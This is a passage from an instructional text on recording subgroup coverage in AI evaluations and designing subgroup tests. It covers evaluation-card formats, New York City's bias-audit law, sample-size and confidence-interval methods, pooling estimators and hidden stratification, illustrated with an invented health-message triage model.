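None of these counts reflects how many people a product affects. Walston and colleagues did not record how many hospitals or patients use each product, so the 21% that passed could serve most of the patients or only a few.

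## Recording what was and was not tested

When a published report gives no result for a subgroup, readers usually can't tell whether the developer skipped the test, had too few cases, or got a bad result and left it out. The team that ran the tests knows, so a coverage audit should record the reason before people move to other jobs and forget it.

Part of the record covers the whole test and gives the exact version of the model, its intended use, the date, the metric, the lowest acceptable score, and the source of the list of categories. Knowing the source helps a reader guess what the list leaves out. A list based on patient records, for example, omits people who never registered. The rest of the record has a row for each category.

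Suppose that the invented health service tests version 1.2 of its model on the 2,000 messages in its coverage table, and that it requires a sensitivity of at least 75% in every category. The model again flags 180 of the 200 urgent messages: 157 of 162 in English, 20 of 35 in Spanish and all 3 in Vietnamese. Three of the rows might look like this:

| Category | Messages | Urgent | Flagged | Status | Decision |
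|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 350 | 35 | 20 (57%) | Tested and failed | A nurse sorts these messages by hand until a new version passes |
| Vietnamese, under 65 | 30 | 3 | 3 (100%) | Too few cases | Sort by hand; collect about 300 more messages |
| Vietnamese, 65 and over | 0 | 0 | None | Not tested | Sort by hand; ask clinics how these patients get in touch |

### Choosing the status

A simple rule is to compare the 95% confidence interval with the minimum. English gets "tested and passed" because its whole interval, 93% to 99%, is above the 75% minimum, and Spanish gets "tested and failed" because its whole interval, 41% to 72%, is below it. When the interval includes the minimum, the status is "too few cases". The model flagged all three urgent Vietnamese messages, which would make Vietnamese look like its best language in a table of percentages alone, but three messages are too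 few for it to pass.

"Not applicable" is for categories that will not occur when the model is in use, and it needs a stated reason. In the breast screening studies, images from Fuji machines would be "not tested", but images of women with implants would be "not applicable" because the system's own rules exclude them. The label can become wrong when the product changes. If the invented service's app does not accept photographs, messages with photographs are "not applicable" only until an update allows them.

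The team should also list the cases it left out and why. Suppose it dropped another 40 messages because its nurses could not agree on which were urgent. If 25 of those were in Spanish, the test probably lacks many of the hardest Spanish messages, and the real sensitivity may be lower than 57%.

The decision column is there because a team can identify a gap and then do nothing about it. Accepting the risk is a legitimate decision, but the record should name the person who made it and give a date for reviewing it.

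### From model cards to Evaluation Cards

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for reporting tests. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card, a short document describing a model's intended uses and its performance, including results for different groups. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that this format predates today's general-purpose models. The model card has no instruction to link each claimed ability to a particular benchmark and no dedicated section for safety tests.

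The audit card proposed in *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adds the circumstances of a test, such as who the auditors were, who paid them and how much access they had to the model. It also lists "obsolescence criteria", changes that would make the results out of date, such as substantial further training.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 0 to 2 for each part of an audit card. The average was 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer had chosen and paid them. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and justifying that choice. This suits readers who are looking for omissions, because an admitted gap is easier to act on than one they have to discover.

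EvalCards have a field for the languages in which developers evaluated a model. Developers often evaluate models in fewer languages than they advertise. Dhar and colleagues used public documents to fill in cards for three models. According to its announcement, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 119 languages, but the researchers had to check the benchmarks to find that the tests covered 63. Google listed languages that Gemini Flash 2.0 was "trained to work on" without specifying whether it had tested the model in them.

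The cards have "N.A." wherever the researchers could not find the information, whatever the reason. For example, all the safety fields for Qwen3-4B-Base are "N.A.", which could mean that the developer ran no safety tests or that it ran some and did not publish them. Only the developer could replace "N.A." with one of the five statuses.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that doesn't require developers to fill in forms. It combines public test results with descriptions of benchmarks and automatically marks what is missing. Readers can choose a technical or plain-language view. The plain-language view might state that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model.

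Their survey covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The median benchmark had 3 of the 28 documentation fields they looked for (10.7%). The 28 fields include the benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations.

This figure probably makes benchmark authors look worse than they are. The system takes much of its information from automatically generated descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. For the other two-thirds, a blank field may mean only that the software had not yet processed the benchmark's documents. Even so, someone who wants to compare many models quickly would have to find and read those documents.

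The survey also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers can seldom check one organisation's score against another's. That party was not necessarily the developer, since the data include many results from independent leaderboards. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 comparisons. Differences in how they ran the tests may explain some of this, but Reuel, Chim and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

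### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144, one of the most specific laws on publishing subgroup results, covers automated tools that employers use to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists the detailed rules as adopted and effective from July 5, 2023.

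Under these rules, set out in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest one to get an impact ratio. For tools that score applicants, the auditor instead uses the share who score above the median. The employer must publish the results, the number of applicants in each category, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool.

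The law sets no minimum impact ratio. Many auditors and researchers compare impact ratios with 0.8 because US regulators have long treated a ratio below this as a rough sign of possible discrimination, under the "four-fifths rule".

Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must then give their reasons, and the employer must still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate. An example in the rules has 2,571 applicants with known sex and ethnicity, so the exclusion applies to categories of 51 people or fewer. One such category, Native American or Alaska Native women, has 17 applicants, 7 of whom were selected. Auditors could therefore leave out its impact ratio of 0.79, the only one in the example below 0.8.

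Leaving the ratio out is statistically reasonable, because selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised it to 0.90. If the auditor follows the rules, readers can still calculate the ratio from the published selection rates. A properly done exclusion is therefore close to labeling the result "too few cases".

The threshold would work better as a minimum number of people than as a percentage. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a category of 1,900 people, which is plenty for a reliable estimate. In another of DCWP's examples, with 168 applicants, a category of four people makes up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor must calculate an impact ratio for it.

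Auditors must also give the number of people left out of the calculations because their sex or ethnicity was unknown. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, show how much these people can matter. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $k$, and $x$ further applicants are of unknown ethnicity, the group's true selection rate is at its most extreme when all $x$ belong to it:

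$$\frac{k}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{k+x}{n+x}$$

In the larger of the two examples, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people were of unknown sex or ethnicity. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 66%. If the comparison group's rate stayed the same, the impact ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27.

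When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to real audits that disclosed how many applicants' groups were unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. These applicants are very unlikely to all belong to one group, but when the researchers assumed instead that they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure was still 28%.

### Whether employers comply

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and the required notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues searched from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of the 500 use software to track applicants.

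These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that decides it does none of these things needs no audit and does not have to announce that decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the audit requirement did not apply or the tool was simply not tested.

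Employers must give the date when they started using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it for 86% of the published audits. The law also requires a new audit every year that the tool stays in use. They found 25 reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of them.

Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP.

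DCWP has agreed to make most of the changes that the Comptroller recommended. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicted that the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff, would enforce more aggressively. It advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The law firm's forecast concerns the department's work in general, so it is not evidence that more employers now comply with this law.

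### Duties in the EU and for US medical devices

The EU's AI Act is broader and requires developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to look for gaps in their data, monitor their systems after release, and document accuracy overall and for the specific groups of people a system is meant for. Regulators can demand the full technical file, but the public has no general right to see it, so outsiders may not be able to check it for missing groups. The Act originally applied these duties to hiring tools from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

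Article 55 of the Act sets extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Dhar and colleagues recommend putting the evidence from these tests in EvalCards.

The US FDA's draft guidance on subgroup results for medical devices is not binding. The reviews that found few subgroup results mostly cover devices authorised before the draft came out in January 2025, so they cannot show whether the guidance has made a difference.

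Laws may also require an evaluation without specifying what a report on it should contain. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 frameworks for governing AI, including laws and company policies, and found that most gave little guidance on rigorous reporting.

### Complete records that mislead

A team can fill in every field and still hide a failure by merging categories. Suppose a later version of the invented model catches all 35 urgent Spanish messages but misses all 3 urgent Vietnamese ones. If the team combines the two as "other languages", the row shows 35 of 38, or 92%, with a confidence interval of 79% to 97%. The merged category therefore passes, and its row doesn't show that the model missed every urgent Vietnamese message.

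Real reports also merge results in this way. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, reported safety as one average over six datasets, so Dhar and colleagues could not tell how the model did on particular risks such as toxicity or bias. New York's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted the audit. This matters because employers set different cut-off scores and may get very different results.

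The choice of data can make a record almost meaningless. The rules allow "test data" when there is too little data from real use, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores are unrelated to sex or ethnicity, so with enough applicants every impact ratio will be close to 1, however the tool scores real applicants.

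Selective summaries are another problem. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards even when data on ethnicity or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A team can also report only the metric that looks best. For example, reporting only sensitivity for the Indian health messages would hide the main problem, which was false alarms.

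A record can also become outdated. If the invented service replaces version 1.2 with version 1.3, the old table describes a model that no patient is using. New York does not require audits to include a version number, so when selection rates changed between 2023 and 2024, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether the tool had changed or only the applicants. Some employers and auditors also posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require version numbers, permanent copies and a central public collection of audits.

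### Costs and benefits of documentation

Poor documentation shifts work from the people who ran a test to everyone who reads about it. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the New York audits and extracting the results. A standard file format would have saved much of that time.

Good documentation also takes time to write. Reuel, Chim and colleagues argue that manual forms make developers repeat work they have already done for model cards, and that developers have not widely adopted such forms. Their system collects the information automatically, but it cannot recover what nobody wrote down. For example, its field for a test plan published in advance was empty for every benchmark.

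There is still little evidence that these formats lead to better decisions. Some people Reuel, Chim and colleagues interviewed said that Evaluation Cards saved them time, but the interviewers had built the system. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their format is useful in practice, and propose measuring how long a card takes to write and how well readers understand it.

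A coverage record takes less work than most documentation if the team produces it during the test. The program that scores the model can also count the cases and positive cases in each category and fill in the version and date. People still have to explain the exclusions and decide what to do about each gap. This takes longer, but those decisions are necessary even without a record.

The table can also have too many rows. If the invented service divided its messages into 96 cells, most rows would be marked "too few cases", and few people would read them all. The service could instead publish a row for each language, age band and channel, and add only the broadest combinations that lack enough cases, such as Vietnamese speakers aged 65 and over. It could keep the full table in a file for anyone who wants to check a narrower group.

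## Designing and running a subgroup test

The invented health service's record lists Vietnamese speakers under 65 as "too few cases" and older ones as "not tested". Measuring how well the model works for them will take many more Vietnamese messages, and the service gets only about 600 a month, 60 of them urgent. The test could take one month or nine, depending on what the service wants it to establish.

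### Settling the design before the results arrive

Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory tests, which are meant to provide conclusive evidence, from exploratory tests, which are meant to find problems worth investigating. A confirmatory test needs a hypothesis fixed in advance and has to account for everything else that could affect the results. Because these requirements are so hard to meet, they regard most well-known subgroup evaluations as exploratory. A confirmatory test is most feasible with few groups and a narrow question, such as whether the model catches at least 75% of urgent Vietnamese messages. The service should write down the question, the metric and the number of cases before anyone sees a score, because a team that picks its groups as results arrive can nearly always find one that looks bad.

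The team also has to decide who runs the test. Developers know how the parts of a system fit together, while outsiders are more credible but often see only inputs and outputs. The service could have its developers run the model and Vietnamese-speaking nurses decide which messages are urgent without seeing the model's output.

The next step is to decide what to test. Barocas and colleagues point out that a system for identifying faces depends on another system that detects them, so a test using only detected faces will miss the detector's failures. The invented service has the same problem with phone messages, which software transcribes before the model reads them. Testing the model on corrected transcripts would hide any trouble the software has with Vietnamese. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that system prompts, tools and memory can change how an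 AI agent behaves even when the underlying model stays the same. The service should therefore test the model with the settings it plans to use and keep them fixed until the test ends.

Laboratory tests are cheaper than tests in actual use, but they leave out real conditions and the people who act on the output. Because a nurse already sorts the Vietnamese messages by hand, the service can run the model on the same real messages without showing staff its output or affecting anyone's care.

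Other differences between groups can distort a comparison. If most Vietnamese messages come through the app and most English ones by phone, a gap between languages could be a gap between channels. Testing only app messages would remove that difference, but it would miss any failure specific to Vietnamese phone calls. Similarly, Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test only in good light would miss the difference. They prefer to test each group under a range of conditions, though this takes more cases.

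### Choosing a metric and a standard

People can disagree about the metric. One team that Madaio and colleagues interviewed was building a system to detect fraudulent money transfers. The fraud specialists wanted it as strict as possible, while the business side did not want to label almost every client a fraudster. The team "gave in to the commercial point of view", and the people whose payments the system might block took no part in the discussion. In the invented service, nurses might care more about false alarms and patients about missed emergencies, so it makes sense to measure both and consult both groups.

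Some common metrics are poor for comparing groups. Precision, the share of flagged messages that really are urgent, depends on how common urgent messages are. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% in two languages. If 10% of messages are urgent in one language and 5% in the other, precision is 67% in the first and 49% in the second, although the model is equally good at recognising urgency in both. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), who present a software toolbox for subgroup testing in *meval*, warn against comparing groups on measures built from precision, including the F1 score.

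They also show that a summary metric can miss a gap between groups. They trained a model to read chest X-rays and measured how well it recognised images with no disease. Specificity at the chosen threshold differed significantly between racial groups, but AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones across all thresholds, did not differ significantly. The service should measure sensitivity at the threshold in use, because that threshold determines the results patients receive.

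The service then needs to decide what scores are acceptable. It can set a minimum score for every group, or limit how far one group's score may fall behind another's. A model that catches 97% of urgent English messages and 80% of Vietnamese ones meets the service's 75% minimum despite a 17-point gap. A limit on the gap alone would allow a model that catches only 60% in both languages, and a developer could meet that limit by making the English results worse. A service that cares about both safety and equal treatment therefore needs both standards.

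How large the gap looks also depends on how the service expresses it. In the 97% and 80% example, the model misses 3% of urgent messages in English and 20% in Vietnamese, nearly seven times the rate. The ratio of the two sensitivities, however, is 0.82, which sounds tolerable and would satisfy the four-fifths rule. Barocas and colleagues recommend thinking about error rates here because they relate directly to harm and because readers tend to stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100.

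### Getting enough cases

The most direct source of test messages is live traffic. The service can label every Vietnamese message and, to save work, only one in ten of the rest. This oversampling gives a fair score for each group but distorts the overall score if the raw counts are added together. Suppose the model catches 48 of 60 urgent Vietnamese messages and 89 of the 94 other urgent messages in the sample. Each of those 94 represents ten messages, so the correct overall estimate is (48 + 890) out of (60 + 940), or 94%. Adding the raw counts would give 137 out of 154, or 89%.

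The score will be biased if the model's mistakes affect which messages enter the test. If nurses read only the messages that the model flags, they will never find one it missed, and its sensitivity will look like 100%. Complaints make sensitivity look too low by bringing in too many missed messages. If missed messages are twice as likely as caught ones to enter the test, a model with a true sensitivity of 90% will appear to have a sensitivity of about 82%.

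Collecting more cases does not remove bias from the way they are sampled. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed this using PRISM, a set of conversations in which users rated chatbots' replies. They sampled rejected replies at about twice the rate of other replies, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The paper recommends random sampling in which every case has a known chance of selection.

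When traffic contains too few examples from a subgroup, testers can collect data from that group directly. Gender Shades found that darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one existing set of face images and 4.4% of another, so it built a new set from the parliamentary websites of three African and three European countries. The new set was well balanced by sex and skin tone, but it consisted of official portraits with similar poses and lighting, which are weak evidence of how a model performs on snapshots taken in the dark. The invented service could pay Vietnamese speakers to write messages, but someone describing imaginary chest pain will probably write more clearly than someone who has it. Barocas and colleagues add that collecting data this way can put an extra burden on groups that are already disadvantaged.

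Translated or computer-generated cases are the fastest to get. The service could translate 139 urgent English messages in an afternoon, but the translations would describe the problems of English-speaking patients, in the translator's style. Generated messages may be tidier than real ones, and a model may perform unusually well on text from a similar model.

Their labels need checking too. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test of routing messages in 12 languages to the right department, uses labels from one family of language models. A model from another family agreed with 313 of the 322 labels, or 97%. In Spanish it agreed with 24 of 28, which gives a 95% interval of 69% to 94%, so label quality in that language remains quite uncertain. Two models can also make the same mistake. Clearing a model on such cases alone would be unsafe, but a very bad result on them is a useful early warning while real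 messages accumulate.

### How many cases, and how long they take

To estimate a sensitivity $p$ to within a margin $w$ at the 95% level, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

positive cases. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 139 urgent messages. Since a tenth of the messages are urgent, the service has to label about 1,390 Vietnamese messages, which takes 2.3 months to collect.

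Walston and colleagues got the same figure of 139 when they examined studies of AI products that detect tuberculosis on X-rays. They estimated that 14 of 21 datasets might be too small to compare the sexes. The total number of patients needed rises steeply when the disease is rare. One study, in which 0.2% of the 3,047 patients had tuberculosis, would have needed about 85,000 patients of each sex.

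Comparing two groups takes more cases, because both scores are uncertain. The team also has to choose the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if the difference is real. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of positive cases needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

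where $\bar p$ is the average of the two sensitivities. Detecting 80% against 90% takes about 199 urgent messages in each language, or 3.3 months of Vietnamese messages. English messages are plentiful, though, and using five times as many of them cuts the Vietnamese requirement to about 110, or 1.8 months.

The same approach gives the time for other questions. Apart from the estimate to within 5 points, these figures assume 80% power, and both comparisons with English use equal numbers in the two languages:

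| Question about Vietnamese | Urgent messages | All messages | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sensitivity above 75%, if it is really 90%? | 54 | 540 | 0.9 |
| Is sensitivity above 75%, if it is really 85%? | 133 | 1,330 | 2.2 |
| What is sensitivity to within 5 points, if it is near 90%? | 139 | 1,390 | 2.3 |
| Is it different from English, if the two are really 80% and 90%? | 199 | 1,990 | 3.3 |
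| Is it less than 5 points worse than English, if both are really 90%? | 566 | 5,660 | 9.4 |

The service could therefore check the minimum standard after one month and keep collecting messages for the comparison. It should plan both analyses in advance, since checking every week and stopping at the first good result would make the model more likely to pass by chance. Narrower groups take longer to test. If older Vietnamese speakers send 10 urgent messages a month, estimating the model's sensitivity for them to within 5 percentage points would take 14 months.

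### Intervals for small samples and repeated cases

The textbook confidence interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small groups with high scores. If a model catches 19 of 20 urgent messages, it runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses the Wilson interval for measures such as sensitivity. With $\hat p$ as the observed share and $z$ as 1.96, it is

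$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 19 out of 20, this gives an interval of 76% to 99%. After one month with 60 urgent Vietnamese messages, the model would need to catch at least 52 for the whole interval to be above the 75% minimum. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% has about an 86% chance of catching that many.

Repeated messages from one patient make such intervals too narrow. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the effect of such repetition can be by reanalysing the errors of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. Treating the clips as independent gave strong evidence that particular combinations of race and gender had problems beyond the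 separate effects of each. Averaging each speaker's clips first removed that evidence, but the separate effects of race and gender remained.

The simplest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen message per patient. If that discards too many messages, the service can keep them all and collect more to make up for the correlation between messages from the same patient. With an average of three urgent messages per patient and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the usual correction raises the number required from 139 to about 223.

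### Testing many groups at once

At the 5% significance level, a test of a group with no real difference has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the service tests 12 independent groups and none has a real difference, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The Holm–Bonferroni version, which Sutariya and Petersen use, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. If four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, three are significant without a correction. Bonferroni requires 0.0125 or less, so only the smallest remains significant. Under Holm–Bonferroni, 0.015 also remains significant because the limit for the second test is 0.0167, but 0.03 does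 not.

Correcting for multiple tests makes the service more likely to miss real problems. With 199 urgent messages in each group, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 80% and 90%. A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests lowers that chance to about 47%, and restoring it to 80% takes 349 messages per group. If the service compared all 12 groups with one another, it would run 66 tests, and with 199 messages per group it would have about a 28% chance of detecting any particular gap of that size.

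To avoid so many tests, Sutariya and Petersen compare each group with people who differ from it on every attribute. For instance, they would compare women under 25 with everyone aged 25 or over who is not female. This method can miss poor performance. Suppose a model does equally badly for young women and older men, and equally well for young men and older women. Comparing young women with older men shows no gap, and neither does comparing young men with older women. If the four groups are the same size, comparing the sexes or the age bands shows no gap either. Checking each group against a fixed minimum would reveal the problem.

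How strict to be depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. At the invented service, a false alarm means labelling another batch of messages, while a missed problem means patients wait too long. It would be reasonable to correct for multiple comparisons among the few planned tests that will support public claims, and to follow up weaker signals elsewhere without treating them as proven.

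Requiring every group to pass a minimum makes it more likely that at least one will fail by chance. If each of 12 groups has 60 urgent messages and a true sensitivity of 90%, each group has an 86% chance of passing, but the chance that all 12 pass at the first attempt is about 16%. Most of the groups that fall short would need more test cases rather than a better model.

### Why "no significant difference" can mislead

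Suppose the service compares 60 urgent messages in each language, and the model catches 54 in English and 48 in Vietnamese. The p-value is about 0.13, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from 3 points in favour of Vietnamese to 23 points in favour of English. If the true rates were 90% and 80%, a test of this size would have only about a 33% chance of detecting the gap.

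Herlihy and colleagues tested a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. They detected no difference between groups in the share of returning patients that the model missed. Because the uncertainty intervals were so wide, they concluded that the samples were too small, not that the model worked equally well for everyone.

Showing that performance is similar across groups requires setting a tolerance in advance and obtaining an interval for the gap that lies wholly inside it. If the service will accept Vietnamese sensitivity up to 5 points below English, the interval must exclude any shortfall larger than 5 points. The 566-message test in the table applies this requirement, which is why showing that a gap is small can take far longer than finding a large one.

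### Borrowing strength from other groups

Waiting 14 months for older Vietnamese speakers is unattractive, and statisticians have ways to get a better estimate sooner by using results from related groups. In the structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues, each group's score is a sum of terms. For group $a$ in the invented service, it could be

$$\mu_a = \theta_0 + \theta_{\text{language}} + \theta_{\text{age}} + \theta_{\text{channel}} + \theta_a$$

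where $\theta_0$ is a common starting level and $\theta_a$ belongs to that group alone. If the starting level is 90%, and the model does 8 points worse in Vietnamese and 4 points worse for people over 65, the sum for older Vietnamese speakers is 78% before their own term. Data from younger Vietnamese speakers and older English speakers both contribute to that figure.

The method chooses the terms by minimising

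$$\sum_a \frac{(\mu_a - Z_a)^2}{\sigma_a^2} + \lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

Here $Z_a$ is the group's measured score and $\sigma_a^2$ is its variance, so precise scores count for more. The second part is a penalty on every term except $\theta_0$. Each group keeps its measured score when $\lambda$ is zero, and every group gets the same score when $\lambda$ is very large. The researchers choose a value in between by repeatedly fitting the formula to part of the data and checking it on the rest.

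One test of structured regression used records of 73,988 hospital admissions of people with diabetes, treating the full set as the truth and drawing samples of 5,000 from it. Race, age and gender gave 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than 10 cases in a sample of 5,000. One, Hispanic women over 80, had six. Over 20 samples and six performance measures, structured regression was much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older methods that pull each score towards the average did about as well overall. Structured regression also made the confidence intervals up to 20% narrower, and they still contained the truth about as often as they should. At best, that is like having about 50% more cases, which helps, but a group of six patients would still be equivalent to only about nine.

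### When pooling hides an outlier

Pooling works by assuming that groups resemble one another, so it is least reliable for a group that does not. A standard formula makes this easy to see. If $d$ is the variance of a group's measured score and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of true scores between groups, the pooled estimate is

$$\gamma \times \text{measured score} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{predicted score}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d}$$

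Suppose the invented model catches only 10 of 20 urgent messages from older Vietnamese speakers. The other groups average 90%, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then $\sigma^2$ is 0.0025, $d$ is about 0.0045 and $\gamma$ is 0.36, so the pooled estimate is 76%. This is just above the service's minimum, although the interval from the group's own data, 30% to 70%, is entirely below it. With 200 cases and the same 50% score, the pooled estimate would fall to 56%, but the model would already have missed 100 urgent messages.

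Structured regression has a separate term for each group, so it can represent an outlier, but the penalty shrinks that term most when the group is small. In the speech recognition data, the method pulled the estimates for the groups with the highest and lowest error rates towards the middle. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents another method with the same tendency and warns that it could make a model look fairer than it is.

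The service should therefore publish the raw count and its interval next to any pooled estimate. The group's status in the record should depend only on the raw interval, so that a group with too few cases is not recorded as "tested and passed" because its pooled estimate is good.

### Newer methods

SureMap also builds each group's score from the effects of single attributes and their combinations, but it tunes the amount of pooling differently. Khodak and colleagues compared it with structured regression on three datasets. SureMap was significantly more accurate on two and sometimes better on the third, a set of speech recordings. Most of the benefit came from the overall average and single attributes, and little came from more complicated combinations.

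SureMap can also use results from other organisations that run the same model. It needs only their group averages and counts, not their patients' records. The researchers trained a model on Californian census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested it in 49 other states and Puerto Rico. Sharing results typically halved the error of the group estimates and reduced it in all but two places. The invented service could ask its supplier for Vietnamese results from other clinics, although patients there might write differently.

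Other methods combine a few expert labels with many cheap ones. In the basic version, a language model grades every case, and experts grade a random sample to correct the result. Suppose the grader marks the invented service's model right on 94% of all 600 Vietnamese messages. On a random 100 of them, the grader marks 93% right and the nurses mark 88% right. The grader's figure is 5 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 600 is 89%. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) applies this idea to many subgroups or tasks at once.

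Kawano and colleagues combined such corrections with pooling. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task, using a tenth of 9,324 questions, or about 27 per type. Scoring each type separately gave a typical error of 8.2 points, and pooling alone barely reduced it. Adding information on how often earlier models had answered each question correctly, and on which types of task belonged together, cut the error to 5.9 points, about as much as doubling the sample would. But using a single weak model's answers as predictions, without adjusting how much to rely on them, raised the error to about 10.6 points.

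A team cannot know in advance which method will suit its data, so Kawano and colleagues also developed a way to check. It fits each method to four-fifths of the labelled cases, compares the estimates with raw scores from the remaining fifth, and corrects for the noise in those raw scores. In tests on PRISM, the corrected check estimated the chosen method's error at 1.07 times its true value, on average. Without the correction, the estimated error was four times too high, which could lead a team to reject a good estimate or pay for labels it doesn't need.

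These methods can produce an estimate even for a group with no cases, if the team has other information about the group. The invented service could calculate a sensitivity for older Vietnamese speakers before labelling any of their messages. Kawano and colleagues say it is still unclear when such estimates are reliable, so the service's record should still list the group as "not tested".

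## Finding weak subgroups that nobody named

A subgroup test checks only the groups a team has listed, and some of the worst failures occur in groups that nobody thought to list. In one early example, a radiologist reviewed the errors of a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

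Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They marked which test images showed a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition, and scored the two groups separately. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had a drain, so they counted for more in the overall score. The patients without a drain needed the model most, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

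The researchers called this hidden stratification, meaning that a dataset contains unrecognised subsets on which a model performs differently. A breakdown by age or sex would probably have missed the drains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the general point that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the metadata (recorded attributes) available to developers.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. In the first, a specialist labels finer categories in advance. These labels showed that a hip-fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% caught only 90.0% of 38 subtle fractures, but the method works only for categories the specialist thinks of. In the second, someone reads the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern.

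The third way is to let an algorithm search. The researchers used k-means, which sorts cases into a chosen number of clusters by similarity. On the pneumothorax images, 17% of cases in a cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the method found nothing useful, although the model was known to be weak on degenerative joint disease.

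### How slice discovery works

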